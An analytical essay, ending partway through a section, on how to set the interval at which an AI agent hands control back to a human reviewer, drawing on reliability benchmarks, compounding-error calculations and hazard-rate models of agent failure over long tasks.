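# How Often an AI Agent Should Hand Control Back to a Person, and How to Set the Interval from Reliability Data

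## Why should an agent hand control back before the task is finished?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as searching a database, editing a file or running a program, and reading each result before it acts again. Each action is a step. A company might give an agent 100 supplier invoices to reconcile, so the agent has to match each invoice to a payment in the bank records and keep a running balance of what the company still owes. Suppose each invoice takes one step. The agent can work through all 100 before anyone looks, or stop along the way so that an accountant can review the work so far. Each stop is a checkpoint, and passing control to the accountant is a handback. The interval, k, is the number of steps between two handbacks. The accountant reviews the work ten times if k = 10 and once if k = 100.

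### The two extremes

At k = 1 the accountant approves every invoice, so a mistake she notices never reaches the next step, but she saves very little time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had eight people supervise existing agents through five tasks and then interviewed them. One participant said "I'd rather do it myself" about the prospect of checking every step.

People also pay less attention as they approve more requests. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention,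 since most prompts probably concern harmless commands. But the company also paid 1,053 professional testers to work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The exact rates may not apply to an accountant working on her own ledger, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. Those limitations don't explain the decline within a session as easily.

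At the other extreme the accountant looks only when the agent has finished. If the agent matched invoice 8 to the wrong payment, the running balance is wrong for the 92 invoices that follow, and she has to find the fault somewhere in a hundred entries. Seven of the eight people whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed disliked reviewing only at the end. A pause button did not solve the problem for them: six of the eight said that being able to take over at any moment still left them unsure when to check. (In a later test with 48 people, stops along the way shortened the work.)

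### How small errors compound

Suppose the agent handles each invoice correctly with probability 0.95. It gets the first two right with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the first 20 right with probability 0.95 to the power 20, or about 0.36. Alenezi (2026) uses this last example in *From Determinism to Delegation* to argue for human checkpoints. The probability of getting all 100 right is about 0.006, or roughly one run in 170. If the agent hands control back after every five invoices, each group of five is error-free with probability 0.77, and when the accountant finds an error, the agent redoes five invoices instead of a hundred.

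*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a run without errors falls to a chosen level s. If each step succeeds with probability p, the answer is about ln(s)/ln(p). For s = 0.5, that gives 14 steps at p = 0.95, 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. Raising the per-step success rate from 0.99 to 0.999, an improvement of less than one percentage point, therefore makes the run ten times longer.

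Sinha and colleagues state that the calculation assumes each step has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before it, and that the agent never corrects its own mistakes, so one error fails the task. Neither assumption holds in general. Step accuracy fell as a task went on in their experiments, and coding agents routinely run tests and fix what fails.

Alenezi calls the formula an upper bound because real errors are correlated and can cascade. That looks wrong as a general claim. Suppose an agent misreads the task in one run out of 20 and gets every step of that run wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 19. Its average step accuracy is 95%, so the formula gives a 36% chance of completing a 20-step run without errors, but the true figure is 95%. Self-correction also raises the true figure above the formula's, while accuracy that declines during a run lowers it. Setting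 k for a real agent therefore requires measuring its performance over whole runs of steps, and three terms describe what to measure.

S(k) is the probability that the k steps after the last verified state contain no error that spoils the result. A mismatch that the agent repairs two steps later, for example, does not count as such an error. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. S(k) is that probability with the period measured in steps.

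The failure curve plots the probability of failure, 1 − S(k), against the number of steps, k, for one agent in one domain. Under the assumptions above, an agent with p = 0.95 has a failure probability of 0.05 at one step, 0.23 at five, 0.40 at ten and 0.64 at twenty.

The hazard at step k is the probability that the step fails, given that all earlier steps were correct. It equals (S(k−1) − S(k)) / S(k−1), with S(0) = 1. In the invoice example the hazard is 0.05 at every step, so an agent that has made no errors so far is as likely to fail at step 40 as at step 4. If the hazard rose, the agent would become more likely to fail the further it got from the last review.

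### What a handback is for

The compounding argument supports one reason for a handback, which is that errors take less work to correct. When a review finds an error, the agent returns to the last verified state and redoes the work from there, a procedure called rollback. The agent has less to redo when reviews are closer together.

People also take control back because the agent was never clear about what they wanted. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants complained that the agent had produced something far from what they had intended, and that an earlier stop would have allowed a clarification. Such uncertainty is common in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify why Claude Code stopped, based on a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The agent stopped to present a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to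 clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. Neither kind of stop necessarily means that something had gone wrong.

Rollback does not help with actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or emailing a supplier. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls from its public API, and Claude classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible.

The last reason is accountability. Alenezi argues that an agent may generate code or propose a change, but human engineers remain answerable for the outcome and so need approval workflows and records of who decided what. In one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed, for example, the agent recommends a fix for a system fault and an engineer carries it out.

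An interval based on reliability serves the first of these purposes well and the others poorly. S(k) indicates how much work is at risk after k steps, which a person needs to know to limit how much has to be corrected. A regular review may catch a misunderstanding by chance, but ambiguity tends to arise at particular points, often at the start, and a test on clearly specified tasks would not reveal it. The agent needs to stop before an irreversible payment, whether that falls on step 3 or step 47. An accountant who must sign the books has to review them even if the agent has never made an error.

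### Where current products place handbacks

Claude Code has several modes that hand control back to the user at different points. According to Anthropic's documentation, Manual mode stops the agent before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In plan mode, the agent reads and proposes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the user approves it. A third mode lets the agent edit files freely within the working directory, and the user reviews the changes afterwards. Interactive sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code now start by default in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. If that model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

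Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, or users may reject a plan to refine it. All three explanations are consistent with the percentages.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a restricted environment in which Codex, the company's coding agent, works without asking for approval. The approval policy determines which boundary, if any, Codex stops at. Under "on-request", it stops when it needs to go beyond that environment. Under "untrusted", it stops before any command outside a trusted set, and under "never", it does not stop for approval. The prompts go to the user unless the user assigns eligible ones to a reviewing agent.

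Other tools let the agent itself hand control back. *Human in the loop*, a guide from ZenML, a company that makes software for running machine-learning systems, describes an agent that looks up a topic, drafts a summary and then calls a tool named "ask_question". The run pauses and the software saves its state, so an operator can answer hours later. The agent then continues from the same point and publishes the summary. ZenML recommends this for actions that are hard to undo and for judgement calls that a model should not make.

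Some products also limit the agent by count. GitHub Copilot's agent mode in Visual Studio Code has had a setting for the maximum number of requests, with a default of 25. This is the closest to a fixed k, although the same default applies to both a trivial edit and a delicate database migration. At the other extreme, some teams review only finished work. Anthropic reports that the robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the completed code changes in the morning.

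Most of these stops are not checkpoints like the one in the invoice example, where the accountant checks whether the last ten entries are right. A permission prompt, for instance, is about whether the agent may run its next command. Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent systems in 2025 and found that when an agent paused, it did so because it could not proceed, for example without a password, and hardly ever to let the user confirm the work so far. The nearest thing to a true checkpoint is an option that Microsoft describes for Copilot in its Visual Studio development program, which lets a programmer review all changes since she last kept or undid some, though she still has to decide when to look.

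### How long agents run, and how often people step in

Anthropic's autonomy study measured how long Claude Code worked before it stopped because it had finished, had a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

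A count of actions is a better guide to k than minutes, because a faster model takes more steps in the same time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports such counts from about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. The average was about five for users whom Anthropic's classifier rated as novices at the task, and about 12 for those it rated as experts. These figures exclude non-interactive use, where runs may well be longer.

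The numbers are similar outside coding. Pan and colleagues found that, of 60 respondents with agents in production or pilot use, 68% let the agent take at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% allowed fewer than 5. In interviews, teams said their limits depended on how complex the problem was, how unpredictably the agent planned, and how long a run took. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own networks. Respondents answered between July and October 2025, so today's limits may be looser.

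As Claude Code users gain experience, they more often let the agent act without approval, but they also interrupt it more. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically; by 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. New users interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though experienced users may also bring harder tasks.

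On the company's API, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If complex tasks are also the longest, oversight is lowest where errors have the most room to compound.

Anthropic nonetheless concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It points to an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic cautions that this measures how difficult a task is for a human, not how long the agent runs. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, a 50% chance of success at five hours would imply a 95% chance only for tasks that would take a person about 22 minutes. That assumption may not hold, but the calculation makes short intervals look less like excessive caution.

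## How does reliability fall with length in different domains?

To choose k for the invoice agent, the accountant would want its failure curve on invoices. Few such curves exist for any kind of work. Most agent benchmarks give one success rate for a mixture of short and long tasks, so they don't show how far an agent gets before it fails. Three studies from 2026 deliberately vary task length. One measures it by the number of edits to a document, another by the time a person would need, and the third by the number of steps the agent has to take.

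### Repeated edits to 52 kinds of document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft Research benchmark that uses real documents from 52 professional domains, including Python code, accounting ledgers, recipes, music notation and crystallography. A model edits one document repeatedly, and the benchmark measures how much of the original content survives.

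Laban and colleagues paired every editing instruction with its reverse so that they could check thousands of edited documents without needing a correct answer for each. In one accounting task, the model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense. A fresh session then has to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger. A scoring program for each domain compares the content of the two versions on a scale from 0 to 100. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it sharply.

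Each edit is one interaction, and an edit followed by its reverse is a round trip. The main experiment ran for ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The last column below shows what the final score would be, by calculation, if every round trip had preserved the same share of the content as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | First score compounded ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
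| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

All 19 models lost content, about half of it on average. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would not have shown which was more reliable on long tasks.

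The domain mattered as much as the model. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python was the only domain where most models met that standard, with 17 of the 19 ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in only 11 of the 52 domains. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* puts the average loss at under 1% for Python workflows, compared with 19–34% for strong models across all the domains. According to the same note, the score does not measure whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user, so a 20% loss does not mean that one job in five fails.

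Models did best on repetitive, heavily structured files and worst on ordinary prose. After a single round trip, GPT 5.2 averaged 97.3 on science and engineering documents, 95.6 on code and configuration files, 91.5 on structured records such as ledgers, and 89.9 on everyday documents such as recipes. Laban and colleagues link this pattern to earlier findings that models do best in domains where a program can check the answer during training. That seems plausible, although the document features they measured had only modest effects. Ledgers are fairly structured, but their category still scored second lowest, so our accountant should not use results from code to predict reliability on ledgers.

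A round trip does not show which of its two edits went wrong. The scores may also be somewhat too high, because an incomplete first edit is easier to reverse. In a sample of about 12,400 edits, a judging model classified 17% as carrying out only part of the instruction.

An interaction is also much bigger than a step. In the main experiment the model rewrote the files in one response. When the researchers gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing them and running code, the models made roughly 8 to 12 tool calls per task. If a task there means one edit, 20 interactions come to something like 200 steps. (The tools did not help. GPT 5.4 finished at 68.3 with them and 71.5 without, though Laban and colleagues used a basic setup and say that a better one might do more.)

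No scores for newer models appear to be public. In the GPT family, the final score rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4 in 16 months, so the table probably understates what agents can do now. It is unclear whether the gap between Python and other domains has narrowed.

### Why the average curve flattens

Compounding Gemini 3.1 Pro's first score ten times predicts a final score of about 72, but the model scored 80.9. It lost 6.5 points in its first two round trips and only 0.3 in its last two. The other models in the table also scored higher than compounding predicts, some much higher.

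Repetition probably explains part of this levelling off. Most documents came with fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so later round trips reused earlier pairs. In a separate test on one document per domain, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single pair ten times. Its score fell from 94 to about 87, but fell to 67 when the pairs alternated. The score of an agent that keeps getting new kinds of request might not level off in the same way.

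Gemini 3.1 Pro's score must also have risen in some rounds, because its drops added up to 22.2 points per run on average but its net loss was 19.1 points. Pooling easy and hard documents can flatten an average too, even if the risk for each document never changes.

In runs of 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score kept falling, though more slowly, from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100. However, these runs repeated the same instructions many times.

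Average scores fell smoothly, but individual runs fell in sudden, large drops. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least 10 points. Critical failures caused between 80% and 98% of the total loss, depending on the model. In other round trips, the document often came back nearly intact. The better models made about as many small errors as the others, but their critical failures came later and in fewer round trips.

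The share of runs with at least one critical failure is DELEGATE-52's closest measure to a failure curve. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 6.5% after one round trip, 26.6% after five and 38.1% after ten. If the risk had stayed at 6.5% per round trip, the share would have reached 49% after ten. For Claude 4.6 Opus, it rose from 13.7% after one round trip to 49.7% after ten, compared with the 77% that a constant risk would have produced.

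The ten-point threshold is arbitrary, though. One wrong total can spoil a ledger while barely changing the score, so 1 − S(k) could be much higher by an accountant's standard. The stronger models' errors may also be harder to spot. Missing content accounted for 70–73% of the loss in the two weakest models but only 22–27% in the two Claude models, where most of the loss came from content that was present but wrong.

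### Software, web research and document processing

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, prepared 396 tasks in three domains and sorted them into four bands by the time a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten models with publicly downloadable parameters attempted each task three times under each of two control programs, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

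A run could earn partial credit. In one software task, the agent had to repair code that sent too many queries to a database. It earned 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for reducing the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. The average credit across all ten models under the simpler control program was as follows.

| Domain | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
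|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

As tasks got longer, credit on software tasks halved, while credit on document processing barely changed. This looks like the reverse of DELEGATE-52, where code declined least, but the two sets of tasks are very different. In DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues asked for edits that preserve a file's content. Here, the longest software tasks involve work such as moving a codebase from Python 2 to Python 3, and document tasks include converting and merging data files, so "software" and "documents" are too broad as domains for setting k.

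The averages also combine models of very different ability. On software tasks of more than 30 minutes, the four strongest models succeeded completely in 75–82% of runs, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 12% and Llama 3.1 8B in 0.5%. Most of the fall to 0.44 therefore comes from weaker models that few people would choose for such work. The weaker domain also varied by model. On the longer tasks, GLM-4.5 Air succeeded in 77% of software runs but only 50% of web research runs, whereas Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 12% of software runs and 68% of web research runs, so a single software failure curve for all models would fit neither of them.

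Khanal and colleagues argue that reliability falls faster than compounding predicts. They assume that each band of tasks is twice as long as the one before, and show that two models, Qwen3 30B and Mistral Nemo, did worse than the compounded rate. By the same calculation, the success rate of DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models, should have fallen from 92.9% on the shortest tasks to about 55% on the longest, but it achieved 79.8%. The average over all ten models was also above the prediction, at 52% instead of 11%. These comparisons depend on the assumed doubling, and the bands contain different tasks, which may differ in difficulty as well as length.

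The test setup may also have exaggerated the decline on long tasks. The software stopped any run that reached a limit on steps or input text, and the agent got credit only for what it had finished. A slow agent that was still making progress would look the same in the results as one that had gone wrong.

### Human minutes and agent steps

Reliability on document processing stayed flat partly because the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how much work the agent has to do. Khanal and colleagues found that some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls in a correct solution, while software tasks that take a person as long need 15 to 25. For example, a person merging two spreadsheets may have to go through them row by row, while an agent can write a short program to merge them.

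Suppose a document task takes 6 calls and a software task takes 20, a person would need an hour for either, and every call succeeds with probability 0.98. The document task then succeeds about 89% of the time and the software task about 67%. A review after every half-hour of human-equivalent work would come after roughly 2 to 5 calls in the document task and 8 to 17 in the software task.

This matters for METR's 50% time horizon, estimated at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, because that figure counts the time a skilled person would need. METR first estimated time horizons on software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines whether the result carries over to other kinds of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, horizons in other domains have also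 grown exponentially, but their lengths differ. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the invoice agent's horizon were a tenth of its coding horizon, an interval based on the coding figure would be ten times too long.

The accountant could not get her curve from a horizon, even one measured in the right domain. A horizon is a single point, usually the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time, and it is estimated from whole tasks of different lengths, while S(k) concerns the first k steps of a task that may be much longer.

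Human time can also make a task look easier for an agent than it is. The research organisation Epoch AI gives the example of OSWorld, a benchmark of simple tasks on a desktop computer. People took a median of about 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time, when the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. Agents at that time could already handle some coding tasks that take people much longer. Those OSWorld scores are now out of date, and by May 2026 The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks benchmarks, listed a top score of 83.4 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version.

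Steps are the natural unit for k, but two agents can take very different numbers of steps to do the same work. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and benchmarks, published results for agents diagnosing faults in computer systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while the smaller Gemma 4 31B averaged 58 turns and scored 37%. A company that changes its model would therefore have to measure the curve again.

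The newest models have been scored in many domains, but few results show how their reliability changes with task length. *DAYJOB*, from Surge AI, a company that sells data for training and testing models, includes a benchmark of professional spreadsheet work. The best model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 43.1%, and GPT 6.2 Astra scored 29.7%. Spreadsheet work is evidently still hard, but a single score per model doesn't show whether the agents went wrong early or late in a task.

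### A curve counted in steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varied the number of steps directly. Its four tasks are artificial, so that a program can verify each answer exactly. In the first three, a model keeps several account balances up to date through a series of operations, tracks a variable among distractions, or applies a series of edits to a short text. In the fourth, an agent uses tools to follow a hidden chain of nodes and has to inspect each node to find the next. Nine models produced 10,664 runs.

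Mittal then compared three shapes for each combination of model and task: geometric decay, in which each step carries the same risk of failure; a straight line; and a threshold, where success stays high up to some length and then collapses. Geometric decay fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations, and the threshold fitted best in the other 8. Because the comparison only ranks these three shapes against each other, the best of them may still not fit the data closely.

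Reliability fell most steeply in the hidden-chain task. The last row of the table is the average of all nine models, calculated from Mittal's figures.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
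| Average of nine models | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell from 0.87 at 8 steps to 0.13 at 16. If the risk of failure had been the same at every step, the rate at 16 steps would have been about 0.76. Every rate in Mittal's results for this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

Most of these models date from 2024, and a current agent might follow the chain for far longer than 16 steps. Errors also do unusual damage in these tasks, because one wrong turn in the chain or one bad edit ruins everything after it. The results are better evidence that reliability can drop sharply than of the task length at which to expect the drop.

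Mittal reports a mean per-step success rate of 0.61 and projects from it a success rate of 0.42 for eight-step tasks, but 0.61 to the power 8 is only about 0.02. The projection makes sense only if Mittal calculated eight-step success separately for each combination of model and task and then averaged the results. For example, two agents with per-step rates of 0.99 and 0.23 average 0.61. Over eight steps, the first succeeds 92% of the time and the second almost never, for an average of 46%. An interval based on that average would be far too short for the first agent and far too long for the second.

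The other is step accuracy, which fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal reads this as a rising hazard, but the figure includes steps taken after an error. In the text-editing task, one early mistake makes all the later versions wrong, so accuracy would fall during a run even if the risk of a first error stayed constant. The hazard is the risk of an error in runs that have made none so far, so step accuracy alone does not show whether it rises.

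Mittal also tried to separate the effect of taking more steps from that of reading more text. Models did worse, and declined faster, when they saw a shortened history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, drives the decline. But shortening the history also removed some of the models' own earlier reasoning, so the test changed two things at once.

Laban and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 scored lower when it had more text to handle. After 20 interactions, it scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing unrelated files from the main experiment raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. A larger document gives the model both more to read and more to get wrong, so the cause of the lower scores is not settled. Still, an interval set from tests on short ledgers may be too long for large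 ones.

### Two meanings of "cliff"

One meaning of the claim that agents "fall off a cliff" is that many runs fail at about the same length. On the hidden chain, for example, nearly all of Qwen2.5-72B's runs survived 8 steps, but few survived 16.

The other is that a single run fails suddenly, when one edit ruins a large part of a document that was fine until then. DELEGATE-52 contains many such runs, but they fail at scattered lengths. Suppose each run is perfect until one disastrous step, and each step has a 5% chance of being that step, as in the invoice example. Every run then fails suddenly, but the failure curve across runs is the same gradual one as in that example.

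Averaging over several agents can hide cliffs in the same way. In the hidden-chain results, Claude-3-Haiku collapses between 2 and 8 steps, GPT-4o-mini between 4 and 8, and Qwen2.5-72B between 8 and 16. The average of all nine models declines much more evenly, from 0.80 to 0.64, then 0.29, then 0.10.

An average quality score also doesn't show how losses are distributed across documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final average was 80.9, and the records of individual runs suggest that most documents survived and a minority were badly damaged, rather than every document losing about a fifth of its content. Only 38% of runs had a critical failure, but those failures lowered the score by an average of 19.2 points across all runs, or about 50 points per affected run. The remaining losses averaged only 3 points per run.

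## Does a failure curve show how risk changes within a single run?

Suppose the accountant has reviewed the agent's first 20 invoices and found no errors. To decide when to look again, she needs to know the hazard, which is how likely the agent is to go wrong on each subsequent invoice in this run. Most published curves, including those of Khanal and colleagues, do not measure the hazard because they compare short tasks with different, longer ones, rather than early and late parts of the same task.

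If the hazard falls during a run, the accountant should review early and can then review less often. If it rises, later intervals should be shorter. Researchers have concluded both that the hazard falls and that it rises from the same data, METR's records of how often agents succeed on tasks of different lengths.

### The half-life model

To estimate a time horizon, METR collects tasks, measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and has an agent attempt them. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate, with human time on a logarithmic scale. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50% success.

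In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler curve for the same results. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by the time a person would need. The probability of success then declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, T. The probability of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T), so doubling the length squares the probability.

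The model predicts every other horizon from the half-life, which is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the half-life (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). METR estimated the 80% and 50% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the half-life, or roughly four minutes for an agent with a half-life of five hours.

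Ord judged that his curve fitted about as well as METR's with one parameter fewer, though he did not test this formally. He suggested that it fits because long tasks consist of many subtasks, the agent has to get every one right, and it seldom recovers from a mistake. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

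### The case for a falling hazard

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis. It gives the probability of surviving to time t as exp(−(t/s)^a), where s sets the time scale and a sets the shape. The hazard is constant if a = 1, falls over time if a is below 1 and rises if a is above 1.

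The fitted shape was below 1 for every model and about 0.6 for most. With a shape of 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter whenever the elapsed time doubles. For people, the shape was about 0.37. Newer agents had a lower hazard at every length but nearly the same shape as older ones.

For a fixed 50% horizon, a falling hazard puts more of the risk at the start of a run. If an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours, a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6 instead of 1 cuts its 99% horizon from four minutes to about 16 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain. Anyone who wants to hand over work in intervals that are nearly always correct depends on these horizons.

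### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

A small calculation shows a more basic problem with the Weibull fits. Suppose half of the accountant's ledgers are easy, with a 1% risk of error at every step, and half are hard, with a 20% risk at every step, so the hazard is constant within each ledger. She runs the agent on many ledgers of both kinds and counts how many of the still-correct runs fail at each step.

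| Step | Hazard, easy ledgers | Hazard, hard ledgers | Share of surviving runs on hard ledgers | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 50% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 20% | 12.8% | 3.4% |
| 30 | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 1.04% |

The pooled hazard at step 10 is the average of the 1% hazard on easy ledgers and the 20% hazard on hard ones, weighted by the share of each group's runs that survive the first nine steps. Those shares are 0.99 to the power 9, or 91.4%, for easy ledgers and 0.8 to the power 9, or 13.4%, for hard ones. By step 30, the pooled hazard has fallen to a tenth of its first value because nearly all the runs on hard ledgers have already failed, while the agent's hazard on each type of ledger has stayed the same.

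The pooled hazard is the correct forecast only when the accountant cannot tell which kind of ledger she has and a review has shown that the first nine steps are correct. The risk at step 10 is then 3.4%, because nine correct steps are evidence of an easy ledger. If she knows the ledger is hard, the risk is 20%, the same as at the start. If nobody has reviewed the nine steps, they give her no evidence about which kind of ledger she has.

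*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in general terms, between a marginal hazard, which is an average over all the runs that have survived so far, and a path-level hazard, which depends on the particular task and on what has happened in that run. METR's curve is a marginal average over tasks that differ in difficulty as well as length. Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that averaging over easier and harder tasks would make a constant hazard look like a falling one, though his 2026 post does not return to the point.

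### One curve, three kinds of hazard

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows how little we can learn about the hazard within a task from a curve like METR's. METR's curve has the form S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success declines. Zhao assumes that every task has a Weibull hazard of the same shape, scaled by the task's difficulty. If b = 0.8, a falling hazard (shape 0.8), a constant one (shape 1) and a rising one (shape 2) can all produce exactly the same curve, provided the spread of difficulty between tasks is different in each case.

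In this model, the curve sets only a lower limit on the shape within tasks. If the fitted Weibull shape is 0.6, the shape within tasks is 0.6 or more, so the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. Zhao also simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but varied in difficulty. The fitted shape was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that Ord had taken as evidence of a real decline in hazard.

Running each task more than once can help show how risk changes within a run, while measuring the same curve more precisely would not. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, two separate runs both succeed with probability p², which is the task's pass^2. Squaring p is equivalent to doubling the total risk over the task. With a constant hazard, a task must be twice as long to carry twice the risk, so pass^2 at 30 minutes equals the ordinary success rate at 60 minutes. With a rising hazard, the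 risk doubles sooner, so if the shape is 2, pass^2 at 30 minutes equals the success rate at about 42 minutes. With a falling hazard of shape 0.8, it equals the success rate at about 71 minutes.

This relation still holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks, because the same stretch in time applies to each task. On a scale where each unit is a doubling of time, the pass^2 curve is therefore the single-run curve shifted sideways by 1/a units, so the size of the shift gives the shape parameter a. The shift is exactly one unit for a constant hazard, less for a rising hazard and more for a falling one.

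In the example with two kinds of ledger, two runs of five steps on the same ledger both succeed 50.6% of the time, the same rate as a single run of ten steps. The shift is one doubling, so the method correctly indicates a constant hazard. If every ledger had the pooled hazard from the table, both runs would succeed only 40.9% of the time, the same rate as a single run of about 21 steps.

To apply this to real data, Zhao has to assume that runs of the same task are independent given the task's difficulty, and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. The estimates also depend on METR's formula describing the single-run curve correctly. Reading the result as a hazard within a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. METR's data cannot confirm this, because no task appears at two lengths.

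### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the method to both public releases of METR's results for individual runs, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. No model's 95% interval for the shift was entirely above one, which would have been clear evidence of a falling hazard. A falling hazard is still possible, but Ord's conclusion loses its main support.

Some evidence suggests the opposite. In the older release, the intervals for the five strongest models (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) lay entirely below one, which suggests a rising hazard. Zhao obtained these intervals by comparing only runs from different batches, because runs launched together may succeed or fail together for unrelated reasons.

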